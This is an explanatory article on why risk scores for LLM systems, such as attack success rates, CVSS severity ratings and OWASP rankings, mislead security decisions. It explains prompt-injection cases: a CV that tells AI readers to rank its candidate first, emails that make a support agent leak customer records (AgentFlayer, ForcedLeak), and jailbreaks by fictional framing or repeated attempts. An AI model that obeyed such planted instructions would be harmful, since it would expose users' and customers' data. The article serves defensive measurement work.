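# Why risk scores for large language models often fail to guide security decisions

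## What does an LLM risk score say, and what does a defender have to decide?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, after which it can answer questions, summarise documents or write computer code. Most companies that use an LLM give it standing instructions, connect it to databases and email accounts, and add tools that turn its output into actions. Researchers, security firms and standards bodies publish many scores for the resulting dangers, including percentages from simulated attacks, severity ratings from 0 to 10, graded product assessments and lists of the worst threats. The people who defend these products use the scores to make practical decisions, such as whether to release a product and how to protect it. The scores often give them little help, partly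 because of what each kind measures.

A defender has to protect more than the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "large language model system" for the model and everything deployed with it, including the prompts, document and memory stores, tool connections, monitoring and human operators. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of attacks and defences, includes only the software components and leaves out the people. The wider definition suits a defender better, since an employee who approves each outgoing message may be what stops an attack. An LLM system here means a language model together with the prompts, data sources, tools, permissions and human checks around it. Two systems that share a model can differ greatly in danger. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same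 text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent (an LLM system that carries out tasks by calling tools) with permission to write to a database.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leakage

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to read as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from other content. Developers can mark untrusted passages or add warnings about them, which helps, but Natanzi and Tang stress that such labels do not create a hard boundary. An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the chat and indirect when the attacker plants it in something the model will read later. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling any AI reader to rank this candidate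 first, and the indirect injection succeeds if the recruiter's assistant does so.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a message that would trick people out of their bank passwords, then write it when the user asks for the same message as a prop in a crime drama. Moia and colleagues observe that the literature often uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and the two overlap. The important thing for a defender is what the model's output can affect. The direct effect of jailbreaking a chatbot without tools is only forbidden text, while the same trick on an agent can lead to a command to read, delete or send something.

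Data leakage is the disclosure of confidential information to someone with no right to it. It can happen without an attacker, as when an employee pastes a client's bank details into a chatbot and they later turn up in an answer to somebody else. It is also a common purpose of prompt injection. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, September 2026) reported a set of weaknesses, nicknamed SalesBleed, in the agents that companies build on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Attackers could use prompt injection to reach customer records and then send the data out through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. The remedy for leakage depends on where the data is stored. Natanzi and Tang note that a defence against a model memorising its training data does not stop a search function from giving users documents they should not see.

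### Severity, risk and what is left over

Severity is how bad a flaw could be if someone exploited it, regardless of who is likely to do so or where. The usual scale for software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attaches CVSS scores to published flaws in its National Vulnerability Database, but the database's guide, *Vulnerability Metrics*, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Risk also depends on likelihood and circumstances. NIST's glossary entry for *risk* collects some two dozen official definitions, most of which make it a function of an event's likelihood and the harm it would do. For an LLM system, risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event in that particular system with the loss it would cause.

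Firms can face very different risks from a flaw that has a single severity score. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), Noma Security found that an indirect prompt injection could extract customer data from Agentforce. The flaw, called ForcedLeak, received a CVSS score of 9.4, in the "critical" band. It affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on, a feature that turns entries in a website form into sales records. An Agentforce customer with Web-to-Lead on and an agent that can read every customer's file would face an emergency. One that had never switched the feature on would face almost no risk from the flaw, though the score would still be 9.4.

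Each firm has to add facts about itself to work out its own risk from a published score. CVSS has "environmental" metrics for these facts, but NIST's database leaves them blank and scores only the flaw's innate characteristics. NIST also assumes the worst when a vendor withholds details, so a flaw about which nothing is known gets a 10.0. A very high score can therefore reflect either a severe flaw or missing information from the vendor.

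A control is a technical or organisational countermeasure that makes a harmful event less likely or less damaging. NIST's *security control* uses the words "safeguard or countermeasure". For a language model, a control might be a filter that screens incoming text, a rule that lets the email tool write only to known addresses, or a person who checks messages before they go out. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and NIST's *residual risk* defines it in nearly the same terms.

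Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the risks stay within stated limits. NIST ties assurance to specific claims, which helps because testers can try to disprove them. "The assistant is secure" is too vague to gather evidence on. A more useful claim is "No email from outside the company can cause the assistant to send a customer's record to a stranger." A system may have little residual risk but no assurance, because nobody has gathered the evidence.

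### Four families of score

The scores in use fall into four families. Test rates, above all the attack success rate, give the share of attack goals that testers judged their attacks to have achieved. Severity scores such as CVSS grade a single flaw by its inherent characteristics. Model scorecards grade a whole model, or a product built on one, in several categories. For example, *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, gives Microsoft's agent-building product 7.52 out of 10 for attack surface and 8 out of 15 for defence controls. Rankings order types of risk for the industry as a whole, and the best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation.

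All four are useful, most obviously as a common language. A software maker and a hospital can both read a score of 9.4 as "critical" and know that the other does too. NIST recommends CVSS as a standard measure for organisations that need consistent severity scores.

Simple scores also help teams sort findings quickly. A team with two hundred open findings and a week to work on them has to decide which to handle first, and NIST lists severity as one factor in that decision. Moia and colleagues use scores this way when they grade threats to LLM systems with CVSS and OWASP's risk-rating method. They assume that the system is vulnerable and present the results as references, not exact measurements. That assumption is reasonable in a survey of the whole field, but when judging one product, it would be a serious omission not to check whether the flaw is present.

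The third use is tracking change over time, and OWASP's ranking shows both its value and its limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 edition keeps prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. "Excessive agency", meaning that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third. "Unbounded consumption", where attackers run up costs or exhaust a service, rose from tenth to sixth. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other entries, which range from tampered third-party models to false output that people act on. The entries that moved are a reasonable place to start when planning next year's security training.

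However, a risk's position in the ranking does not measure how often it occurs. OWASP (2026) tested its contributors' opinions against thousands of real incidents, and by incident counts alone prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach the public record. That may well be right, but the counts would also be low if experts overrate the threat because it is easy to demonstrate, and the ranking gives no way to tell the two explanations apart.

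### The customer-support assistant

A company might set up an assistant for its support inbox. The assistant reads each email, retrieves the customer's record from a database, and can send a reply to the customer or pass the case to a colleague. Anyone who knows the support address can send text to the model. Natanzi and Tang find that LLM risks become most urgent where untrusted content, private data and external actions occur together, and this simple assistant combines all three.

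An attacker needs only to send an email containing instructions to look up other customers and forward their details to the attacker's address. If the model follows these instructions, the assistant uses its own legitimate access to do what the attacker could not. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

*AgentFlayer*, by the security firm Zenity, describes carrying out the attack on a similar assistant. Zenity copied a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio and that Microsoft had shown on its YouTube channel. The researchers attacked the copy by sending it emails, and no employee had to click on anything. The first emails got it to disclose the names of its data sources and tools. A later one brought back the whole contents of an internal file, which had only about ten rows because the copy was a slimmed-down version. Another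 brought back as many records from the connected Salesforce database as would fit in one message.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix about two months after the report. The original emails stopped working, and Zenity judged from its own tests that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions. Zenity argues that attackers can always find new wording, and advises companies to limit which addresses can trigger an agent and which tools it has. Zenity demonstrated the original theft, but its article shows no new email getting past the filter, and it has a commercial interest in agent security, so its warning about the fix remains unproven. The "critical" rating doesn't help a defender decide whether to rely on the filter or the restrictions, because it is equally consistent with both.

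A team responsible for such an assistant has a short list of things it can do:

- Block the release, or take the assistant offline, until something changes.
- Add or change a control, for instance a filter on incoming mail or a human check on outgoing mail.
- Restrict what the system may do, by removing the tool that sends messages, say, or by limiting each lookup to the record of the customer who wrote.
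- Accept the risk, because the benefit is worth it and someone with the authority to do so has agreed.
- Test again, because the evidence is thin or the system has changed since the last test.

The first four correspond roughly to NIST's possible responses to risk, which are accepting, avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring it (the last two include insurance). Restriction is technically a kind of control. It is listed separately because it removes something from the product, which the people who wanted the feature will have opinions about, and because it can still work when the model is fooled.

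Suppose an assessment rates the assistant "high risk, 8.7". On the CVSS scale, "high" covers scores from 7.0 to 8.9. The team can't tell from this score whether to launch on Monday, because there is no agreed value above which a launch is wrong. It also can't tell whether a mail filter would help more than a limit on lookups, because the score doesn't account for either. Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on how often hostile emails arrive, how many records one reply can carry and how much a leaked record would cost the company, and the team can't work out any of these from 8.7. Nor can it tell whether more testing is worthwhile, because the assessment doesn't include the number of attacks tried or the skill of the people who tried them. If the 8.7 belongs to a flaw in the underlying platform, the score would stay the same even if the team removed the assistant's ability to send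 messages.

A rating of "high" does not identify which control to apply first. Natanzi and Tang give that priority to five different kinds of deployment and recommend different first controls for each. For an assistant that searches private documents, they begin with access checks before retrieval. For a coding assistant with terminal access, they begin with a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can do little damage. For an agent that handles email, they begin with narrower tools and human confirmation. The choice of control depends on what the system reads, what it can reach, and which of its actions can't be undone. Their survey turns these into questions for a review before release, and the support team could answer most of them in an afternoon. The team would then have a sensible list of candidate controls, but no estimate of how much any of them would reduce the risk.

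Natanzi and Tang advise against setting priorities only by the percentage of attacks that succeed in a test, even though that percentage comes from actual attempts. They argue that a jailbreak that usually works on an isolated chatbot may matter less than an indirect injection that succeeds less often against an agent with access to private documents and email.

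## What does an attack success rate measure?

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage that Natanzi and Tang distrust as a sole guide. It is the usual result of red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming and found an ASR in 66 of them. An ASR of 5% can mean that one attack in twenty gets through, as a defender would probably assume, but it can also mean several other things, depending on how the testers ran the test.

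### How testers arrive at the percentage

A test of the customer-support assistant would start with a list of goals, such as getting it to send another customer's home address to an outsider. An attack method then turns each goal into actual emails, perhaps by hiding the instruction in a complaint about a late parcel, or by having a second language model reword the instruction whenever the assistant ignores it. The testers also choose the system's settings, including its standing instructions, its tools and its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. At most temperatures, the assistant can refuse an email on one attempt and send the address when it receives the same email again.

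A judge then decides whether each response achieved the goal. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model with written criteria. Finally, the testers combine the verdicts into one percentage. Suppose they send 20 emails for each of 50 goals, and 30 of the 1,000 emails succeed, achieving 15 different goals. The rate is 3% if the testers count emails and 30% if they count goals.

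Studies use the term attack success rate (ASR) for different measurements. Most jailbreak studies report the share of goals achieved. Dziemian (2026) reports the share of attempts that succeeded, based on more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in a public competition held by the security firm Gray Swan. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as successful only if it works on every repeat, to filter out lucky hits. If each try at a goal has a 50% chance of success, ten tries give a 99.9% chance of at least one success and a 0.1% chance of ten.

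### The quantity behind the percentage

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful. They start from medical trials. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, doctors care about that figure mainly as an estimate of the survival rate among everyone they mean to treat. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. An ASR is also an estimate. Its estimand is the probability that an attack goal of a certain kind would succeed against the system under certain conditions, and the testers have to specify the kind of goal and the conditions.

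A threat model does this. Chouldechova and colleagues give it three parts: a criterion for success, a population of goals, and the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows and can do. For the support assistant, success could mean that a customer's data reaches someone with no right to it. The goals would be what thieves want from a customer database. The conditions might allow the attacker to send any number of emails but not to read the assistant's instructions or change its temperature.

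Two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first conceptual coherence, which requires the two estimands to be quantities it makes sense to compare. For example, if more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on an old one, that would not show that the new drug is better. The second condition is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to measure its estimand. The definition behind the estimand must also be sensible as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety.

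An earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), went further and concluded that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later position is easier to defend because it allows comparisons when testers have matched their estimands.

### What extra attempts do to the rate

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is then

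1 − (1 − p)^K

since 1 − p is the chance that a single attempt fails and (1 − p)^K is the chance that all of them do. With p = 0.01, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 90 attempts succeed about 60% of the time, and 392 attempts succeed 98% of the time. The attack itself is no better at the end than at the beginning.

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings under which the model writes its answer. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported an ASR of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an established attack called GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. For their own attack, they generated 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to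 pick the one that looked most harmful. For GCG they ran 500 steps of search and then generated one response. The 0.89 therefore estimates how often the best of 392 tries succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single try succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would give GCG the best of 392 strings from its own search. Huang's attack might still have the higher ASR in that test, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

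They also repeated the experiment, taking 49 responses per request at each setting. With one try per request, the ASR on the 13B model stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting, but with the best of 49 tries it rose as the settings became more random. Extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above. This hardly changed the average, but an attacker with 49 tries will often succeed on a request that has a slight chance of success on each try. For example, if attacks on 20 of 100 requests always succeed and attacks on the other 80 never do, the ASR is 20% however often the attacker tries. If attacks on all 100 requests succeed on a fifth of tries, the ASR is 20% for a single try but practically 100% for the best of 49.

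This makes simply repeating a request a serious attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large study of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different judges and the 83% comes from a temperature of 2.0, which few real products would use.

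The effect also appears at less extreme settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent the same model 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. A language model with detailed criteria judged that 50% of the requests succeeded at least once, and an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its success rates don't describe current models, but the arithmetic applies to any model that gives varying answers.

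Newer figures often include the number of attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results that Anthropic published in July. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. This is a much better comparison than 0.89 against 0.31 because the benchmark and the attempt counts are the same for both models, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result. Both companies have since released newer models, and in September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

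The simple formula also overestimates the success rate for Sol. If every attack goal had a 3.1% chance of success per attempt, 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, nearly twice the reported rate. The gap is wider for an older model, Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred, while the formula gives 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. The formula is probably too high because goals differ in difficulty. The easy ones succeed early, and the attacker spends the remaining attempts on goals that may never succeed.

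Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this by letting p vary between goals. They assume that its values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. From this they derive a rule for predicting the rate at a large number of attempts, N, from the rate at a smaller number, n:

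ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n / N)^α

Testers fit α to their data, and a larger α means that the success rate rises faster with more attempts. If 40% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 70% will succeed within 1,000. In their experiments, using 100 attempts per goal to predict the rate at 1,000 gave an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate by the fifteenth.

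Such predictions need care because a single beta curve does not fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried the method on an attack where many goals never succeeded in 100 tries and others succeeded nearly every time, and had to add a separate allowance for goals with no chance of success.

Attackers can also vary their method. PAIR is an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, and its published version comes with three sets of instructions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) combines these with three conversation lengths and tests all nine versions on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The best version succeeded on 69% of goals and the average was 39.7%, but 88% of goals succeeded under at least one version. The average describes how PAIR typically performs, while a defender whose attacker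 has time to try all nine versions needs the 88%.

### Errors by the judge

Judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how these enter the result. When testers take one response per goal and the judge is equally reliable on all of them,

E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

E(ASR) is the rate the test will report on average, and a is the true probability of success by the criterion the testers care about. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes.

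In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with a = 0.5, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each, yet the reported ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. The formula implies that the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, and recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the second. Because the judge is too strict with the first system and too lenient with the second, a buyer comparing the scores would choose the first even though it is no safer.

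False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the strongest models. If the true success rate a is 1%, and a judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, the reported ASR is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because the judge can make a mistake on each one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failures and each goal gets 50 independent attempts, it would report success on 39.5% of the goals for which every attempt failed.

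Real judges disagree by large margins. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages for which models have had little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Under a rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, the attack had an ASR of 96.0%, the highest of the eight attacks in the study. The language model with detailed criteria scored it at 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped anyone commit a crime.

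Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges assess the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks. Two of the judges disagreed about which of two Llama models was more vulnerable. Labels by one of the researchers showed little difference between the models, though one person's labels are a reference point more than the truth. One judge, OpenAI's moderation tool, evaluates only the response and not the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Even so, all eight judges ranked a second attack, which alters the model internally so that it stops refusing, far above GCG, with gaps between 58 and 91 percentage points. A defender can usually trust a gap of that size but should be suspicious of a gap of three points.

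Companies that use off-the-shelf scanners have the same problem. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a popular open-source scanner that sends prepared attacks to a model and reports an ASR for each type. The researchers kept the responses fixed and replaced Garak's own judges, most of which are simple rules, with a language model. The old and new judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and reported rates could shift by as much as 33 points in either direction. The researchers recommend replacing the judge only in the categories where this matters, since language-model judges cost more to run. Their evidence that the replacements are more accurate comes mainly from a third language model, although they also checked it against some human labels.

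If testers label a sample of responses by hand, they can estimate TPR and FPR for their own system and correct the ASR. Rearranging the formula gives a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which recovers a = 0.5 from both 0.46 and 0.60.

### Harmful requests that break no rule

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can mislead if the requests aren't harmful. The 160 requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten for each of 16 categories. Without any jailbreak, the success rate was already between 0.31 and 0.52 depending on the model, and it reached 0.8 to 0.94 in categories such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a journalist or an accountant might want to know.

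A later review checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two clearly broke no rule. Many asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as writing campaign material, without asking it to do so. The original study, which used these requests, had concluded that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. A large part of that figure may be models answering permissible questions.

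Categories also differ in difficulty, so a high ASR for adult content and a low one for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to comparing scores on a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They accept comparing categories if the requests reflect what real users send, since the rates then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in use. This gives the support team a reason to write its own attack goals, even a short list, based on the data and actions it wants to protect.

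### Replies and proposed reporting rules

Most published responses have extended the argument. Promptfoo, which sells red-teaming tools and keeps a database of more than 400 papers on jailbreaks, reports in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that it regularly can't reproduce a published ASR without reconstructing details that the papers leave out. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found that 23 of the 76 papers they examined did not define harm.

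Three proposals from 2026 list what testers should publish. Wan and colleagues focus on the judge, and want each study to state its criterion for harm, check the judge against a small hand-labelled sample, and report the judge's instructions, version and cut-off score. On one set of 1-to-5 ratings, counting scores of 3 and above gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Maple and colleagues ask for the success rate of every version of an attack, the best and average rates, and the share of goals that at least one version achieves. Nguyen and colleagues propose the fullest record, which adds the number of attempts, the rule for stopping, the computing resources and every response in order. They also ask testers to give the unaltered request the same number of attempts as the attack, so that readers can see how much the attack adds to simple repetition.

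All three are researchers' proposals, and company practice varied widely in mid-2026. The technology news site VentureBeat compared what four large developers publish about prompt injection. Anthropic reported rates for four kinds of use, with several attempt counts. OpenAI reported one score, from known attacks on the connectors that link a model to outside services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on a public set of 97 agent tasks. A company choosing between these suppliers could not have directly compared their figures, however carefully each had measured.

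### What a valid rate leaves out

Suppose the support team knows that each hostile email has a 1% chance of extracting a customer's record. It still doesn't know how many emails an attacker can send. Five give about a 5% chance of at least one leak, and 392 give 98%. The number of emails depends on whether the mail server blocks repeat senders, whether anyone sees the failed attempts, and how easily the attacker can open new accounts. The team also needs to know how often attacks happen. An ASR gives the chance of success once an attack is under way, although some commercial scores use it as their measure of likelihood.

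VentureBeat also reported figures that show how much the conditions matter. According to Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures are unusually useful because they show the effect of one control, the safeguards, and suggest another, limiting the number of attempts. Allowing only one attempt, even without safeguards, would have left a lower success rate than allowing 200 attempts with them. A firm may be able to enforce such a limit on an internal tool, but it will struggle to do so on a public inbox, where anybody can write from a new address.

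An ASR also gives every success equal weight. One email might extract a single customer's postcode and another the whole customer database, and each adds one to the count. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity separately for this reason, along with the resources the attacker used.

The rate may also fail to show the benefit of the best control. Suppose the team limits each lookup to the record of the customer who wrote the email. The model will obey hostile instructions as often as before, so the ASR will stay the same if the judge counts every time the model obeys one. If the judge counts only cases where another customer's record leaves the company, the ASR could fall to zero. A filter on incoming mail might halve the rate under either definition. A team whose judge counts obedience would choose the filter and reject the more effective restriction.

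Even a very low attack success rate applies only to attackers like those who took part in the test. After 6,000 attempts on one assistant had failed, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he still wouldn't deploy a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If those attempts were independent and equally good, the chance of success per attempt would almost certainly be below 0.05%. But a more skilled attacker would have a different chance of success, and defences that stop known attacks often fail once attackers adapt to them.

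### Where the rate works well

An ASR works well as a regression test, a test repeated after each change to a system to see whether anything has got worse. The support team could send the same 200 hostile emails every night, with the same settings, number of attempts and judge. If 4 succeed on Monday, someone rewords the standing instructions, and 18 succeed on Tuesday, the team has good reason to undo the change. It doesn't need to know whether the true rates are 2% and 9%, because the errors in the test are much the same on both nights.

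The test stays reliable only while everything else remains fixed. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that repeating a procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison, for example when developers include a benchmark in the training data of the next version. The new version then does well on the test without being any safer. A new model can also respond in a different style, which can change the judge's error rates. When the supplier updates the model, the team should replace some of the emails and label a new sample by hand before it trusts the trend.

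Some red teaming is useful without a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find examples of bad behaviour that nobody had thought of. When Zenity's emails got the replica customer-service agent to send out its records, the important finding was that an outsider could do it at all. Microsoft could start on a fix without knowing whether the emails worked on 5% or 50% of tries, and a company with a similar agent knew enough to ask whether its own could send records to strangers.

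## Do conventional severity scores fit attacks on LLMs?

After testers show that an attack works, someone usually has to grade its severity for defenders. Software vendors and public databases do this with CVSS, which dates from 2005, and they now apply it to flaws in LLM systems too. A few researchers have checked whether it still separates serious attacks from minor ones when the target is a language model.

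### What the older schemes record

Scoring a flaw under CVSS 3.1, still the most widely used version, means rating eight factors. Four concern access: where the attacker has to be (such as anywhere on a network, or physically holding the device), whether the attack is complex, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Three concern damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) and availability (whether the attacker can stop the system working), each graded none, low or high. The last factor, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. A fixed formula turns the eight ratings into the base score.

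The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains CVSS as a scale of severity. CVSS can't measure risk because none of its eight factors covers how many attackers there are, how often they try, or what the data is worth to its owner.

Some of the choices are awkward for an LLM system. Take the support assistant from earlier and the email that makes it send out customer records. The attacker can be anywhere, needs no account and needs no employee to click, and the loss of confidentiality is high. But a scorer could rate the attack's complexity as high, because finding wording that the model obeys takes skill and many attempts, or as low, because anyone can copy an email that works. Whether the scope changes depends on whether the scorer counts the customer database as part of the assistant. The score is 5.9, or "medium", with high complexity and unchanged scope, and 8.6,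 near the top of "high", with low complexity and changed scope.

The score also reflects some controls but not others. If the team limits each lookup to the record of the customer who wrote, the confidentiality impact falls to none, which removes most of the score. A filter that stops half of the hostile emails would probably not change the score, because attack complexity can only be low or high. A filter that stops 99% might raise complexity to high, but so might one that stops 99.99%, which lets through a hundredth as many attacks.

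Two other schemes appear often in work on LLMs. Microsoft's DREAD averages five scores out of 10, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker could find the flaw). The OWASP Risk Rating scores likelihood and impact separately. Likelihood covers the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and number, and how easily they could find and use the flaw undetected. Impact covers technical damage and business damage, such as fines and lost reputation. A table combines the two, so that medium likelihood and high impact give "high". The OWASP rating comes closer to measuring risk than CVSS does, but the scorer has to guess most of the values, because no measurement can show, for example, whether an attacker's motive is a 6 or an 8.

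### Fifty-six attacks under four schemes

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied all three schemes to 56 published attacks on LLMs, along with SSVC, a decision tree that ends in an action such as "defer" or "immediate". They chose eight attacks of each of seven types:

- white-box jailbreaks, which use access to the model's internal values
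- black-box jailbreaks, which need only the ability to send text
- prompt injections
- evasion attacks, which alter a text slightly so that the model misreads it
- model extraction, which recovers training data or hidden instructions
- model inference, which works out whether a given text was in the training data
- poisoning and backdoors, which tamper with what the model learns from.

The researchers judged that experts would need months or years to score everything by hand, so they used the AI systems GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity instead. They averaged the three answers for each factor, rounded the result, and questioned a system when its reasoning looked wrong. For instance, Llama first counted the attacker's own typing as "user interaction", a factor that CVSS reserves for actions by people other than the attacker.

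Mansour Bahar and Wazan then measured how much each factor varied within each type of attack, on the reasoning that a factor with nearly the same value everywhere can't help anyone rank the attacks. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For factors with categories they used entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of attacks with each value. Entropy is 0 when all eight attacks have the same value and 1 when they split evenly between two.

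Most factors varied little across the attacks. Under CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks had "network" as the attacker's position. All eight extraction attacks had high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability, so those three factors had an entropy of 0 within that group. Mansour Bahar and Wazan single out attack complexity as the only CVSS factor with useful variation, but among the poisoning attacks its entropy was 0.81, lower than that of privileges (1.00) or scope (0.95).

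Under DREAD, nearly every attack scored 7, 8 or 9 for damage, and the coefficient of variation for damage was below 10% in five of the seven attack types. Discoverability scores were almost all 5 or 6. Reproducibility varied most, with a coefficient of 17.6% for white-box jailbreaks and a published coefficient of 21.1% for prompt injections, though the eight prompt injection scores give about 15%.

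Under the OWASP Risk Rating, scores for the attackers' skill, motive and number mostly had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 10%, and every extraction attack got 7 for financial damage. The coefficients for technical impacts were much larger, but they mean little because dividing by a mean close to zero makes a trivial difference look large. For evasion attacks, the published coefficient for availability is 83%, even though all eight scores were 0 or 1 out of 10.

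SSVC did no better at sorting the attacks. The scorers put 53 of the 56 at the "proof of concept" stage, meaning somebody has demonstrated the attack but nobody has been caught using it. Of the 48 that were not inference attacks, 41 were rated "immediate", the most urgent of four outcomes, so the ratings would hardly help a team decide which to address first.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing schemes are inadequate for LLMs. They blame the emphasis on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the lack of context about the target, subjective numbers and too few categories. They propose adding factors for harms such as misinformation and lost trust, grading complexity more finely, and using the attack success rate as an input.

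### Other explanations for the low spread

A factor that has the same value for every attack may still be correct. Attackers reach most LLMs over a network, and recording something else just to vary the scores would make a scheme worse. To show that a scheme doesn't fit, researchers would need an independent ranking of the attacks, from recorded losses or a panel of experts, that disagrees with the scores. Mansour Bahar and Wazan have no such ranking, so their study measures how well the factors distinguish between attacks but leaves open whether the scores are valid.

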